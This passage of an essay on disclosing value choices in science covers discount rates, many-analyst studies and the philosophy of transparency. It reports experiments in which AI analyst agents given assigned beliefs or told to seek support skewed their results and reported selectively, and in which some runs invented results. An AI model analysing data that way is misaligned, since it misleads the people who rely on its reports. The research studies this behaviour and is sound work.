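| 2.5% | $120 | $110 to $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $190 to $200 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $310 to $370 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point multiplies the estimate by 2.8, while changing the damage model at a given rate changes it by at most a fifth. The scientific uncertainty is wider than this comparison suggests, because all three models leave out most damage from extreme weather, among other things. Even so, the discount rate is the first place to look for what most affects the estimate.

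Whether the rate also changes a decision depends on the regulation. Suppose a rule benefits only the climate and costs $150 for each ton of emissions it prevents. It is worth adopting at a rate of 2 per cent but not at 2.5. A similar rule that costs $100 a ton is worth adopting at all three rates, and one that costs $400 is worth adopting at none of them.

EPA calculated the rate with a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

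r = ρ + ηg.

As in HM Treasury's discounting, g is growth and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The base rate, ρ, is how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later. Ramsey thought a positive ρ between generations "ethically indefensible". EPA chose ρ and η to make the formula match market interest rates, not on ethical grounds. Economists call this approach descriptive. But interest rates show how people trade their own money now against their own money later. Using them to weigh harm to people who aren't born yet is a value presupposition, and market data can't show that it is right.

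EPA explained this choice and gave the result at each rate, which is roughly what the disclosure test requires. The range it reported was still open to dispute. Between 2017 and 2020 the agency had used rates of 3 and 7 per cent and had tried to count only harm within the United States. A reader who prefers those assumptions won't find a matching figure in the 2023 table.

The federal government no longer uses the estimates. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that there was no longer a uniform federal figure and they would need one in "few to none" of their decisions. The guidance also told them not to put a price on emissions, even where courts require them to quantify emissions. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the figure of $190. In January 2026, Harvard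 EELP's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2017), a regularly updated tracker, still listed the instruction to ignore climate damage as current policy.

Clark's reason for leaving out climate damage was that the estimates are too uncertain, and he lists the discount rate as one of eight uncertainties, along with others such as future population growth. But the discount rate depends on the reader's values, so the damage is a good candidate for disclosure at several rates. Leaving the damage out is still a choice, because it gives the same total as pricing the damage at zero.

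The omission mattered when EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. EPA's analysis had four scenarios, with different assumptions about petrol prices and how much of drivers' fuel savings to count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), repeal had a net benefit in three of them. FactCheck.org's *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (2026) reports that one of EPA's estimates showed a net loss of $180 billion, even without counting health or the environment. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell included health and the environment when they assessed this repeal and the September 2026 repeal of the power plant standards. They estimated that the lost benefits were more than five times the savings.

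### Many teams, one dataset

The presupposition to vary in estimates of the social cost of carbon is well known, but for most studies nobody knows in advance which choices matter. Social scientists began to measure this by giving the same data to many teams and letting each analyse it in its own way.

In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2022 Breznau and colleagues published an experiment in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and support for social policy. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that those teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. When 164 teams of finance researchers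 tested six hypotheses on shared data, their estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

Some of the teams' choices must therefore have been conclusion-relevant. But each team made many choices at once and usually submitted only its final analysis, so it is hard to tell which choices a report should disclose. A split of 20 to nine can also exaggerate the practical disagreement. Two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and a football association might sensibly respond to both results in the same way.

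It is less clear whether the researchers' own opinions influenced their results. Bertran and colleagues note that analysts' prior beliefs had little connection with their findings in the 2018 and 2022 experiments. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cites a more recent comparison of 42 teams with a stated position on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raises support for the welfare state, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 2.8 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

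### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

Recruiting dozens of teams takes months or years, so researchers rarely did it. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents instead. They gave the agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One was the football data. Another came from a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, with the hypothesis that the tools slow people down. The last was a long-running American election survey, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely.

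The agents ran on four language models and decided for themselves how to clean the data, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. Each agent also received one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. A fourth told the agent to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and a fifth openly encouraged it to search for a favourable result. An AI auditor then read the record of every run and rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or used unsuitable statistics. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

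The runs that passed the audit still disagreed, even about the direction of the effect for television news. Replacing the sceptical persona with the one that searched hardest raised the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for television news and by 66 for the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to seek support and just over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Agents with the same persona but different models also reached noticeably different conclusions on the football and programming data, though not on television news. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers who use AI analysts to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

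They also gave AI analysts the documented choices of one of the 29 football teams and let them fill in the rest. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, and none of the undocumented decisions changed the conclusion. The same procedure could directly check a disclosure. If analysts who know only what a report discloses keep reaching its conclusion, the omissions probably don't matter much. The evidence is weaker if the analysts all fill the gaps the same way, as agents built on one model might.

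Researchers can also overlook choices when they study the agents' work. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the runs fell outside their fixed list of categories. In one example, a choice outside the list changed the conclusion.

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone is enough, without any encouragement to search for support. They chose four disputed questions, about the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health and of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, 160 in all. Each agent received its belief in a short paragraph and was asked to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in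 view, and picked one of the 100 to report.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration the gap was 0.020, or 72 per cent of the gap between the human teams. Miao and colleagues then scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes, and a gap of 0.008 remained. The agents' gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times as large as the human teams', so they were imperfect substitutes for people.

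Reviewers could not have caught this by looking for mistakes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and it passed both sides at similar rates. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31. The reviewers often disagreed, so the line between defensible and indefensible analyses is uncertain.

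After one round, the two sides had almost the same results. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. At one point an agent on each side got a small negative estimate from nearly the same simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent with the opposite belief suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and set out to adjust for them. A careful analyst could have responded either way.

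This may explain why Bertran and colleagues saw only a modest difference between agents that thought a hypothesis plausible and those that thought it implausible. Their agents did not have to fit 100 models before reporting one, so their beliefs had fewer opportunities to affect the result.

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could also see which choices affected the results. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and 71 per cent gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration had the largest effect. Using the number of immigrants already living in a country reduced the odds of a positive result by nearly 90 per cent, while using the number of new arrivals multiplied the odds by more than five. Adjusting for lasting differences between countries had a smaller effect, and no single choice determined the direction of the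 estimate. A short disclosure for this finding would start with how the researchers measured immigration.

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. Suppose someone picks one of those analyses at random and gets a result T. For a reported result t₀,

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

One human team's strongly negative result had an m-value of 0.03. If human teams had picked their analyses at random from the same collection, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Among statistically significant results, 40 per cent of the human teams' were below 0.05, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents'. This fits with selective reporting, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, which could also make human results look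 unusual.

The m-value can't replace a test of decision-relevance. A result in the middle of the range can still reverse when one choice changes, and an extreme result may support the same decision as all the others. Readers can tell from a low m-value that a study took an unusual analytic path, but not which value presupposition they should ask about.

### Rerunning published cancer studies

Liu and colleagues applied the method to findings from 20 published papers based on the main US cancer registry. They chose the ten most cited papers that qualified and ten more recent ones. Their agents worked through each paper in five steps.

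1. They extracted the findings and split them into claims that they could check one by one. "The mean age at diagnosis was 63 and the median was 62" makes two claims.
2. They wrote and ran code to reproduce each claim from the registry's data. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5 per cent of the published one.
3. They kept only the findings for which they had reproduced every claim.
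4. They varied up to 20 analytical choices behind those findings, such as which patients to include or which statistical model to use, one at a time.
5. They recorded what happened to the finding and, if it had changed, scored the consequence from 1 to 9.

Scores of 1 to 3 mean the numbers changed but their interpretation did not. Scores of 4 to 6 mean the conclusion needs a qualification or a secondary finding changed. Scores of 7 to 9 mean a main conclusion needs a major qualification, loses its support or reverses. Liu and colleagues adapted the scale from GRADE, a system for rating clinical evidence that gives its top scores to outcomes critical for decisions. Their version, however, measures damage to the paper's conclusions, so it tests conclusion-relevance. A reversed historical trend could score 9 without affecting anyone's treatment. A patient who was close to choosing a different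 treatment might care about a slight change in a survival estimate, even if that change scored only 2.

The agents reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims, or 77.4 per cent, and came close on another 3.5 per cent. Missing or revised data explained most of the 420 failures, and the agents' own errors explained 48. Another 47 failed because the paper didn't fully specify its analysis. Those 47 are the most relevant to disclosure, since readers may need to know about a choice the paper left out. But step 3 removes any finding with a failed claim, so the agents never tested whether the conclusions of these findings would hold under a different choice.

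That left 579 findings. Six AI analysts flagged major effects in 55 of them, or 9.5 per cent. The flags were unevenly spread across papers. The analysts flagged none of the 31 findings in a paper on sex differences in cancer rates, but six of the 20 in a paper on fatal prostate cancer. When agents answered the papers' research questions from scratch, none of their 39 comparable reports contradicted a paper's central conclusion.

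Most of the ten flags that a coauthor with medical expertise checked were false alarms. In two cases, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice. In one of these, an agent used a different set of codes to identify bone cancers, which added 3,974 records. Survival then improved significantly, where the original analysis had found no clear improvement, but the extra records changed which disease the study was about. Seven cases called for only minor qualifications. The remaining case needs further review. The paper attributed a rise in a rare melanoma of the head and neck mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the trends in nasal and other tumours.

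The ten reviewed cases are too few to dismiss the other 45 flags. None of the ten was confirmed, but if they were a random sample, about a quarter of all the flags could still be right. Nobody reviewed a sample of the unflagged findings, so the number of missed effects is unknown. Changing one choice at a time can also miss joint effects.

Still, a disclosure list for most of these cancer papers would probably be short, while one for the immigration question would have to be longer. Many registry findings are counts, averages and trends, which leave an analyst few choices. To answer "Does immigration affect support for the welfare state?", an analyst has to decide what counts as immigration and what counts as support. The difference in method explains some of the contrast, since the immigration agents could change everything at once.

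Computing is now a small part of the cost of such a test. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run of about 100 analyses took 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and mapping the whole immigration question cost about $100. At that price, all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty two-way choices would cost about $17,000, though slow simulation models would cost far more. Computing power is easier to find than someone who knows the registry well enough to see that a different set of codes has brought in the wrong patients. Researchers can use agents to draw up a shortlist of alternatives, but publishing it unchecked may fill their disclosures with ones that no specialist would defend.

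### Which of the choices were about values

None of these AI experiments separated value-laden choices from technical ones. One way to sort the choices is to ask whether people who agreed on all the facts could still have reason to choose differently.

| Subject | Choice | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon | Discount rate | Value-laden | It sets how much harm to later generations counts |
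| Social cost of carbon | Damage model | Mostly technical | Better evidence on the effects of warming would favour one model |
| Television news | How to calculate standard errors | Technical | The answer depends on how the survey sampled people |
| Immigration | Residents or new arrivals | Partly value-laden | Readers may care about one more than the other |
| Immigration | Which welfare programmes to ask about | Partly value-laden | Readers may care more about health care than about pensions |
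| Immigration | Adjusting for differences between countries | Technical | The answer depends on what causes those differences |
| Bone cancer | Which records to include | Technical | The answer depends on which records describe the disease |
| A rare breast cancer | Reading a non-significant result as no added risk | Value-laden | False reassurance and needless worry harm patients differently |

Nyrup's definition would count more of these choices as value-laden, because it covers any contingent choice whose alternatives could affect things people care about. Adjusting for differences between countries would qualify, since it can help to reverse a conclusion about immigration. The agents with assigned beliefs show why the broader definition is useful, since they could favour their own side through choices that look purely statistical. But for a technical choice readers need the reasons for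 thinking one option more accurate, whereas for a value-laden choice they need the result under their own values.

The personas in both experiments differed in what they believed or in how hard they looked for support. No agent was told, for example, that missing a cancer risk is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) proposes varying decisions about what to value in AI answers to open-ended questions. The analysts of the cancer papers instead varied analytical choices within a fixed research question, so their figure of 9.5 per cent does not measure how many findings depend on values. Liu and colleagues describe three of the reviewed cases in detail, and only the one about breast cancer clearly involves a value judgment. An agent had objected that failing to detect an added risk of other cancers does not show that there is none. The reviewer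 thought the objection was reasonable but found that the paper's caveats already covered it.

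## What readers can do with the values they are told

Suppose the toxicologists report that they used a safety factor of 100 and that any factor above 250 would put the town over the limit. A resident who wants a factor of 1,000 can then reject the toxicologists' verdict and still accept their evidence. The philosophers Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott call this backtracking, and many arguments for value transparency assume that readers can do it.

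### Backtracking

In *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, McKaughan and Elliott (2013) discuss frames, which are ways of presenting a finding that emphasize some parts of it and play down others. Communicators need frames to make research understandable, but readers should also be able to work back from the frame to relatively uncontroversial facts and see how the frame fits their own values. Communicators can help by pointing out a frame's weaknesses, preventing misunderstandings, separating well-supported findings from speculation and mentioning the main rival frames.

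Other philosophers apply the idea to value-laden choices in general. In Daniel Steel's summary, quoted by Winsberg, readers undo the effects of values they disagree with, then "track forward" to the conclusions that would have followed from their own values.

Readers can easily replace a value they disagree with when it enters as one number and the report gives the result for each setting. Someone who thinks EPA discounted the future too heavily at 2.5 per cent can read the row for 1.5 per cent. Readers can also do this with a simple classification. Schroeder, in *Democratic Values* (2021), imagines a researcher who counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than as the broader category of sexual misconduct. If the report gives the number of such cases, a reader who would classify them differently can move them from one total to the other.

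The Global Burden of Disease Study shows how hard it can be for readers to use the values they are told. One of the headline findings of its first edition, in 1996, was that psychiatric conditions caused more than a tenth of the world's disease burden. That figure depended on two value choices: the researchers discounted future health, and they gave more weight to health lost in middle age than in infancy or old age. Without these choices, the share fell from 10.5 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers had published both figures and said that the choices reflected value judgments, but they did not qualify the headline. When Schroeder wrote about theGBD more than twenty years later, after the study had dropped both practices, he knew of nobody who had already pointed out how much the headline depended on them.

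A reader in 1996 could have undone the effect of those two choices by finding the right tables. But Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the study's results. A non-expert who wanted to change three of them could not work out the new ranking from descriptions alone, because the choices interact. Schroeder concludes that telling readers about values whose effects they can't trace serves as a warning, which often makes them distrust the study without giving them a way to correct it.

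A decision-relevance test removes part of this difficulty, since the researchers trace how the values affect the finding. In 1996 it would probably have moved the 5.6 per cent figure into the summary, where a health minister deciding how much to spend on psychiatry would have seen it. It would not have given every reader a version of the study based on their own values.

### Winsberg's truck

Winsberg argues that backtracking has a deeper problem than the number of choices, which is that one person cannot hand values to another. A pedestrian who wants to cross the road as a large truck approaches might ask a friend, an expert in the motion of trucks, whether there is time. To answer yes or no, the friend has to judge when the truck will arrive and weigh how bad it would be for the pedestrian to be hit against how good it would be to get across. The problem is how the friend can pass on the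 expertise without imposing that weighting.

The pedestrian could tell the friend in advance to err on the side of safety. Winsberg replies that this is useless unless the pedestrian says how far to err, because someone who put safety above everything else would never cross a road. Values in the sense that matters to science are therefore exact relative weights, like the utilities of decision theory. Two people who both value health and education can still disagree about a pandemic model if they disagree about how much illness would justify closing a school.

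The weights also have to cover every possible consequence. Someone might reasonably take a small risk with the truck for chocolate ice cream but not for vanilla. Publishing a scientific finding has many more consequences, and each has its own weight. Scientists also can't keep their weights out of a decision by following convention. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level because everyone does could have departed from it if enough had been at stake, so following it reflects a judgment that the stakes were not high enough.

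People may not know how they weigh their own values. On Winsberg's account, values are what we have to attribute to people to make sense of their choices as rational, and they need not correspond to anything those people have ever thought. Even someone who watched all their choices could not infer their values from those choices alone, because choices also depend on beliefs. A shopper who picks Rice Krispies over corn flakes may like them better, or may think there was a spider in the corn flakes. Likewise, a scientist may accept a hypothesis because the evidence looks strong or because a mistake would do little harm. Winsberg's entanglement thesis is that neither an observer nor the scientist can fully separate beliefs from values.

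If all this is right, scientists can't write down the values behind a study for the public, nor can the public write down its values for scientists. Scientists can more easily disclose their methodological judgments, such as which dataset they thought better, but Winsberg thinks this helps little. Suppose the friend says that the Acme speed detector shows it is safe to cross, but that the Vandelay Industries detector would have given the opposite answer. Winsberg calls this disclosure "nearly useless" to a pedestrian who is not an expert. It does not reveal how cautious the friend was being, and the pedestrian may be too averse to risk to rely on either detector.

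Winsberg finds the same substitution in Elliott's work on Lyme disease. Researchers worry about the side effects of long courses of antibiotics, while many patients with lasting symptoms would accept those risks for a chance of relief. This is a difference in values, but when Elliott discusses what the researchers should disclose, he lists disagreements about whether the treatment works, studies they judged to be poor and datasets they set aside.

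Winsberg suggests that scientists and the people affected make the methodological choices together, but doubts that this would go smoothly. The scientists would have to explain the choices to a panel of citizens, and could hardly do so without their own values influencing the explanation. Someone would also have to decide who prevails when the panel and the scientists disagree.

### Whether the conclusion survives

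The Acme disclosure is a disclosure of decision-relevance, because the friend changed one choice, saw the advice reverse and reported it. If this disclosure is nearly useless, then much of what the test produces is nearly useless too.

But the pedestrian may need to know only whether the friend's advice holds under the pedestrian's own values, not what the friend's values are. In one version of the example, the friend values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times getting across, and the pedestrian values it at 1,269 times. Winsberg points out that the pedestrian can't work out what the friend would have concluded using the pedestrian's exact number. By the arithmetic of inductive risk, though, the friend should advise crossing if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 1,235, and the pedestrian should cross if it is below 1 in 1,270. The two disagree only if the chance falls between those figures.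 If it is 1 in 10,000, the friend can say, "Cross, unless your life matters to you about 10,000 times as much as getting across." That figure of 10,000 is a switching value, and the pedestrian needs only a rough idea of their own weight to use it.

The same repair works for the speed detectors. Suppose the Acme reading implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit and the Vandelay reading implies 1 in 500. Whichever detector is right, a pedestrian whose weight is below 499 should cross and one whose weight is above 9,999 should wait. The choice of detector matters only to people in between. Winsberg's complaint is therefore fair when researchers say only that another choice would have reversed the result. Researchers who name a decision-relevant choice also have to say whose decision it reverses.

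This answers the points about exact weights and about people's ignorance of their own values better than it answers the point about entanglement. The friend still has to supply the figure of 1 in 10,000, and a friend who dreads accidents may have inflated it without noticing. Researchers can partly get round this by varying their choices rather than their values. For example, the toxicologists' limit stayed the same with a lower threshold for damage, and they can report this without knowing which values inclined them towards the higher threshold.

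If the limit had changed with the bar, however, readers would have needed to know which bar suited their values, and most could not have worked that out. Winsberg's most detailed case, a model of alcohol prices in South Africa, shows that even the number of wealth groups in a model can depend on many preferences together. Readers can also struggle to match their values to an explicit number. No constant discount rate describes people whose interest in their own future drops sharply around the time they expect to die, so their values may match no row in the table.

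Winsberg's argument shows that readers who are told a study's values can't replace them with their own. The test gives readers something more modest. Where a value enters the analysis as a numerical weight, they get a switching value, the weight at which the conclusion would change. Where it doesn't, they get a report of whether the conclusion holds under different values. Such a report is most useful when the conclusion does hold, but non-experts have to trust it because they can't check it. As Schroeder observes, scientists who admit that values affect some conclusions and then add "trust us that this one doesn't" are less reassuring than scientists who could say that values never do.

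### Why a choice was made and what it does

The pedestrian learns something about crossing the road from the friend's switching value, but only about the friend from a weight of 1,234. Nyrup similarly distinguishes retrospective from prospective value transparency. Retrospective transparency means telling people which values motivated or influenced a choice. Prospective transparency means telling them how relying on the result may affect things they care about, and which values would justify relying on it.

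The motives for a choice can be completely unrelated to its effects. Nyrup cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a computer system that identified patients with high needs for public health programmes. Its designers measured need by past spending on healthcare, perhaps only because the data were plentiful. Black patients tend to have less money to spend on healthcare, so the system put them at a disadvantage. A hospital deciding whether to use the system needed to know how it would affect patients, and an honest account of the designers' motives would not have revealed this.

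A test of decision-relevance provides prospective transparency. Researchers could apply it to this system by replacing spending with another measure of need and seeing which patients moved up the list, without having to ask what the designers had been thinking. Nyrup warns that prospective transparency is difficult too, because researchers have to predict the consequences of their choices and readers may understand words such as "health" and "justice" differently from the report's writers. The health ministry's analysts can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by reporting how many healthy years each income group would gain instead of using the word "fair".

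Readers who have only the prospective kind still lack information about motives, which the suspicious resident got from the toxicologists' high bar. Motives are evidence about the choices that nobody tested, so a conflict-of-interest statement can be worth reading even though it doesn't show how the interest affected the result. A researcher who runs the decision-relevance test therefore still has a reason to declare such interests separately.

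### Available, understandable, answerable

A disclosure's usefulness also depends on how much work the experts do after making it. Metzen uses terms from political theory to distinguish three levels. Mere transparency makes information available. For example, after criticism early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government published the membership and minutes of its scientific advisory group. Publicity makes the information understandable to a particular audience. Accountability means the audience can object and the experts have to respond. It can include punishment, but scientists are rarely punished, so Metzen mostly means that experts explain their claims and take criticism seriously.

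The level of disclosure required depends on its purpose. A city manager planning flood defences may only need to know which projection covers the worst case and which covers only the more plausible cases. Mere transparency is enough for that. If experts want to show that values influenced their work only in legitimate ways, they need publicity, which means explaining how strong the evidence is and why they set the standard of proof where they did. If the purpose is to correct mistaken assumptions, experts have to answer their critics. Metzen's example is the women's health movement, which exposed problematic assumptions in medical research and care. Researchers and medical practitioners were part of the movement from the beginning, so the critics had expertise to draw on.

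By this measure, the burden of disease researchers achieved only transparency in 1996, since anyone could look up the figure of 5.6 per cent but hardly anyone knew it mattered. The sentence about a safety factor of 250 achieves publicity for the town. Neither level helps a resident who thinks the toxicologists tried the wrong range of factors, or who wants to know about fertility. That resident needs someone to reply and perhaps run the test again. Accountability matters more for a short list of disclosures than for a complete one, because the people who run the test choose its users and its range.

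Metzen adds that disclosure can backfire in different ways at different levels. At the lowest level, advisers who expect their audience to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate, and if the audience can't judge the advice, the disclosure has made it worse.

### Do disclosures cost scientists trust?

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the damage could be broader. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he argues from the case of climate science that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest with the public. According to Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, John compares publishing the inner workings of science with publishing those of a sausage factory, where showing people how sausages are made does not necessarily help to sell them. Many people have a mistaken "folk" picture of how science should work, for example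 that scientists should never let values influence them or should always encourage debate. When they see real science, they conclude that something has gone wrong and stop believing claims they had good reason to believe. In place of those duties, John proposes that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", a counterpart of wishful thinking.

Part of this is a testable prediction. Elliott, McCright, Allen and Dietz published an online experiment on it in 2017, and Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment with a larger sample in *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022). Participants read about a fictional Dr. Riley Spence, who studies bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in many consumer products, and saw the last slide of Spence's talk. In a third of the slides, Spence disclosed no values. In another third, Spence stated that public health should be a top national priority, and in the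 rest, that economic growth should be. In half of the slides in each group, Spence concluded that BPA harms people, and in the other half, that it doesn't. Participants then rated Spence from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and responsibility.

Hicks and Lobato analysed both sets of data in the same way.

| | 2017 experiment | 2022 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 498 | 988 |
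| Effect of disclosing a value | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.78 to −0.26 | −0.28 to 0.04 |
| Effect of concluding that BPA is harmless | −1.1 | −1.0 |

The replication found no clear penalty for disclosure. The gap between the two estimates is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Hicks and Lobato suggest that during the pandemic people grew used to scientists who talk about protecting public health. The two experiments also recruited participants through different websites and used slightly different rating scales. In both experiments, Spence's conclusion about BPA mattered far more than whether Spence disclosed a value.

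The average of −0.12 combines two disclosures that had different results. In the replication, Spence scored 5.05 without a disclosure, about 5.3 after putting public health first and about 4.6 after putting economic growth first. So the first disclosure seems to have raised trust a little, and the second to have lowered it by rather more. Hicks and Lobato found no good evidence in either dataset for the 2017 paper's claim that people trust scientists who share their values. Even participants who themselves put growth first tended to rate Spence higher for putting health first.

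In a different experiment by Cologna and colleagues (2022), as Intemann reports it, how trustworthy people found scientists did depend on their own values, or on whether they already leaned towards the policy in question. Hicks and Lobato think the effect of disclosure probably varies with the topic. BPA has had little public attention, while climate change, John's example, has been a partisan fight for decades. Hicks and Lobato's sample also contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives.

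None of this directly tests a rule for selecting disclosures. Spence's audience saw one general priority or none, and nobody told them whether that priority had affected the conclusion or what conclusion a different one would have led to. An experiment on decision-relevance would have to compare a long list of presuppositions with a short one that includes the conclusions other values would have led to, and test which list better helps readers choose what their own values support.

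The results suggest why scientists need some rule about what to disclose. If they can choose, they gain by mentioning public health and keeping quiet about growth. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a similar pattern, in which openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Researchers who commit to disclosing whatever would change a decision can't disclose only what flatters them.

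Intemann thinks distrust based on such a mistake is unjustified, and would correct the mistake. Hiding values would reinforce it, and people would feel deceived when they found out, as some did during the pandemic when they noticed that official advice put public health ahead of their children's schooling. John replies that correcting such beliefs is worthwhile but slow, and some decisions can't wait. The delay matters, but scientists who hide their values to win an urgent argument make it harder to persuade people later.

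Other critics object to the attitude behind John's position. It reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer, partly from unsubstantiated fears of suicide. Moore argues that experts' distrust of laypeople can be as serious a problem as laypeople's distrust of experts. Kelsall also rejects John's view in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. So does Figdor (2023) in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, who thinks science journalism exposes its weaknesses. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* that scientists owe the public transparency whether or not it produces trust. If so, the experiments could show how best to disclose values but not whether to disclose them.

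Almassi shares John's doubts about a general norm of transparency, and asks how far back into funding and experimental design experts would have to go. As a substitute, Almassi adopts the philosopher Annette Baier's test, in which experts ask which facts they are relying on people not to know in order to keep their trust. This is an alternative to decision-relevance for shortening the list, and it can require disclosures that decision-relevance would not. If the toxicologists hope that residents never hear about the high bar, they should disclose it, even though it made no difference to the limit. But where most people think science should contain no values, revealing any value could reduce trust in the toxicologists, so Baier's test could require them to disclose nearly all their values.

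### Experts who must explain themselves

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen worries instead about how transparency affects experts. Nguyen starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". Experts whose real reasons are too technical for outsiders will invent simpler ones. Nguyen thinks transparency can also change what experts do, because they come to avoid any action they can't justify to non-experts.

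Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, a group that rates charities for donors. For much of its history, it mainly measured overhead, the share of donations that a charity spends on running itself. Donors could easily understand this number, so charities competed to lower it, and some cut so many staff that their work got worse. Communities can suffer in a similar way. A support programme for LGBTQ people may have good reasons for what it does that only people with the same experiences would fully understand, and it may drop those reasons if it has to justify itself to a hostile public.

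Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption and is sometimes necessary. The compromise Nguyen wants depends on how much is at stake and how much reason we have to distrust the experts. Intemann's norm is already partly such a compromise, because it does not require scientists to explain every choice. Disclosing what would change a decision intrudes even less, since readers need to know the effect of a choice, not the expert's reasons for it. For example, if a pathologist recognises a damaged liver by trained eye, the report can leave that skill unexplained and give only the limit that would have resulted if a second pathologist had read the slides.

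Even so, researchers might respond to the test as charities responded to their ratings. If they have to explain every choice that could reverse a decision, they have a reason to prefer choices that nobody will question. Health economists might keep discounting at 3 per cent because ministries expect it, even when another rate suits the problem better. Nguyen finds transparency less intrusive when the audience is other experts. Researchers could therefore give the full record of their choices to specialists, who can recognise a good unconventional choice, and the short list to everyone else.

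### Working from the public's values

Schroeder would change which values scientists use as well as what they say about them. Scientists who must make a value judgment in a study would use democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives, for the headline results. They could then add a clearly marked alternative analysis based on their own or their sponsor's values. Professional societies, which have more resources than a single laboratory, would find out what the public values on the questions that come up most often.

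If scientists had to base their headline findings on democratic values, readers could know whose values went into a paper without studying its methods. They would only need signs that the work was competent and that the profession enforced the rule. Schroeder also hopes the rule would keep science from splitting into camps. If people trusted only scientists who shared their values, environmentalists and industrialists would each have their own studies, and both could dismiss any disagreement as a difference in values even when one side had made a mistake. Under the rule, two competent scientists should reach about the same headline finding whatever their politics, so a large disagreement would be a sign of error.

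Winsberg's argument applies here too. A public that says it cares about the environment has not told scientists how much else it would give up to protect it, and no survey could collect weights for every consequence of every choice. Schroeder's proposal looks most practical where a value enters as a number that people have already studied, such as the discount rate. It can also rule out extremes. When tobacco companies insisted that nobody had proved a link between smoking and lung cancer, they used a standard of proof far stricter than the public would have wanted.

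Schroeder acknowledges that this leaves some people out. In one example, Sally worries much more about her health than most of her fellow citizens do, and a study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks she should accept that the government may permit it, because her values counted in the process that produced the standard. But she has no such reason to use it in her own garden. For that decision, she needs to know whether the pesticide would pass a stricter standard, so she depends on someone having published an analysis that uses one.

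A decision-relevance test would help Sally by showing which alternatives are worth publishing. Scientists would start from democratic values and use the test to identify exceptions, so the two proposals mostly complement each other. Intemann similarly recommends that scientists rely on widely held values where they can and be open about the values at stake where they can't.

Schroeder's proposal covers only the judgments scientists make within a study and leaves them free to choose their topics. They could study livers and analyse the results according to the public's values, even if the public would rather have known about fertility.

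## Choices that shape the question and can escape the test

Framing choices fix a study's question by determining which options it compares, which outcomes it measures, and which groups and period it covers. Suppose toxicologists make one such choice and examine only the livers of rats exposed to a chemical. They could test every safety factor, statistical threshold and rounding rule in their report for decision-relevance, and the town council reading it still wouldn't learn whether the chemical harms fertility.

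Framing choices are the basis of an objection to the whole test:

1. The test changes a study's presuppositions and checks whether the best of the study's options changes too.
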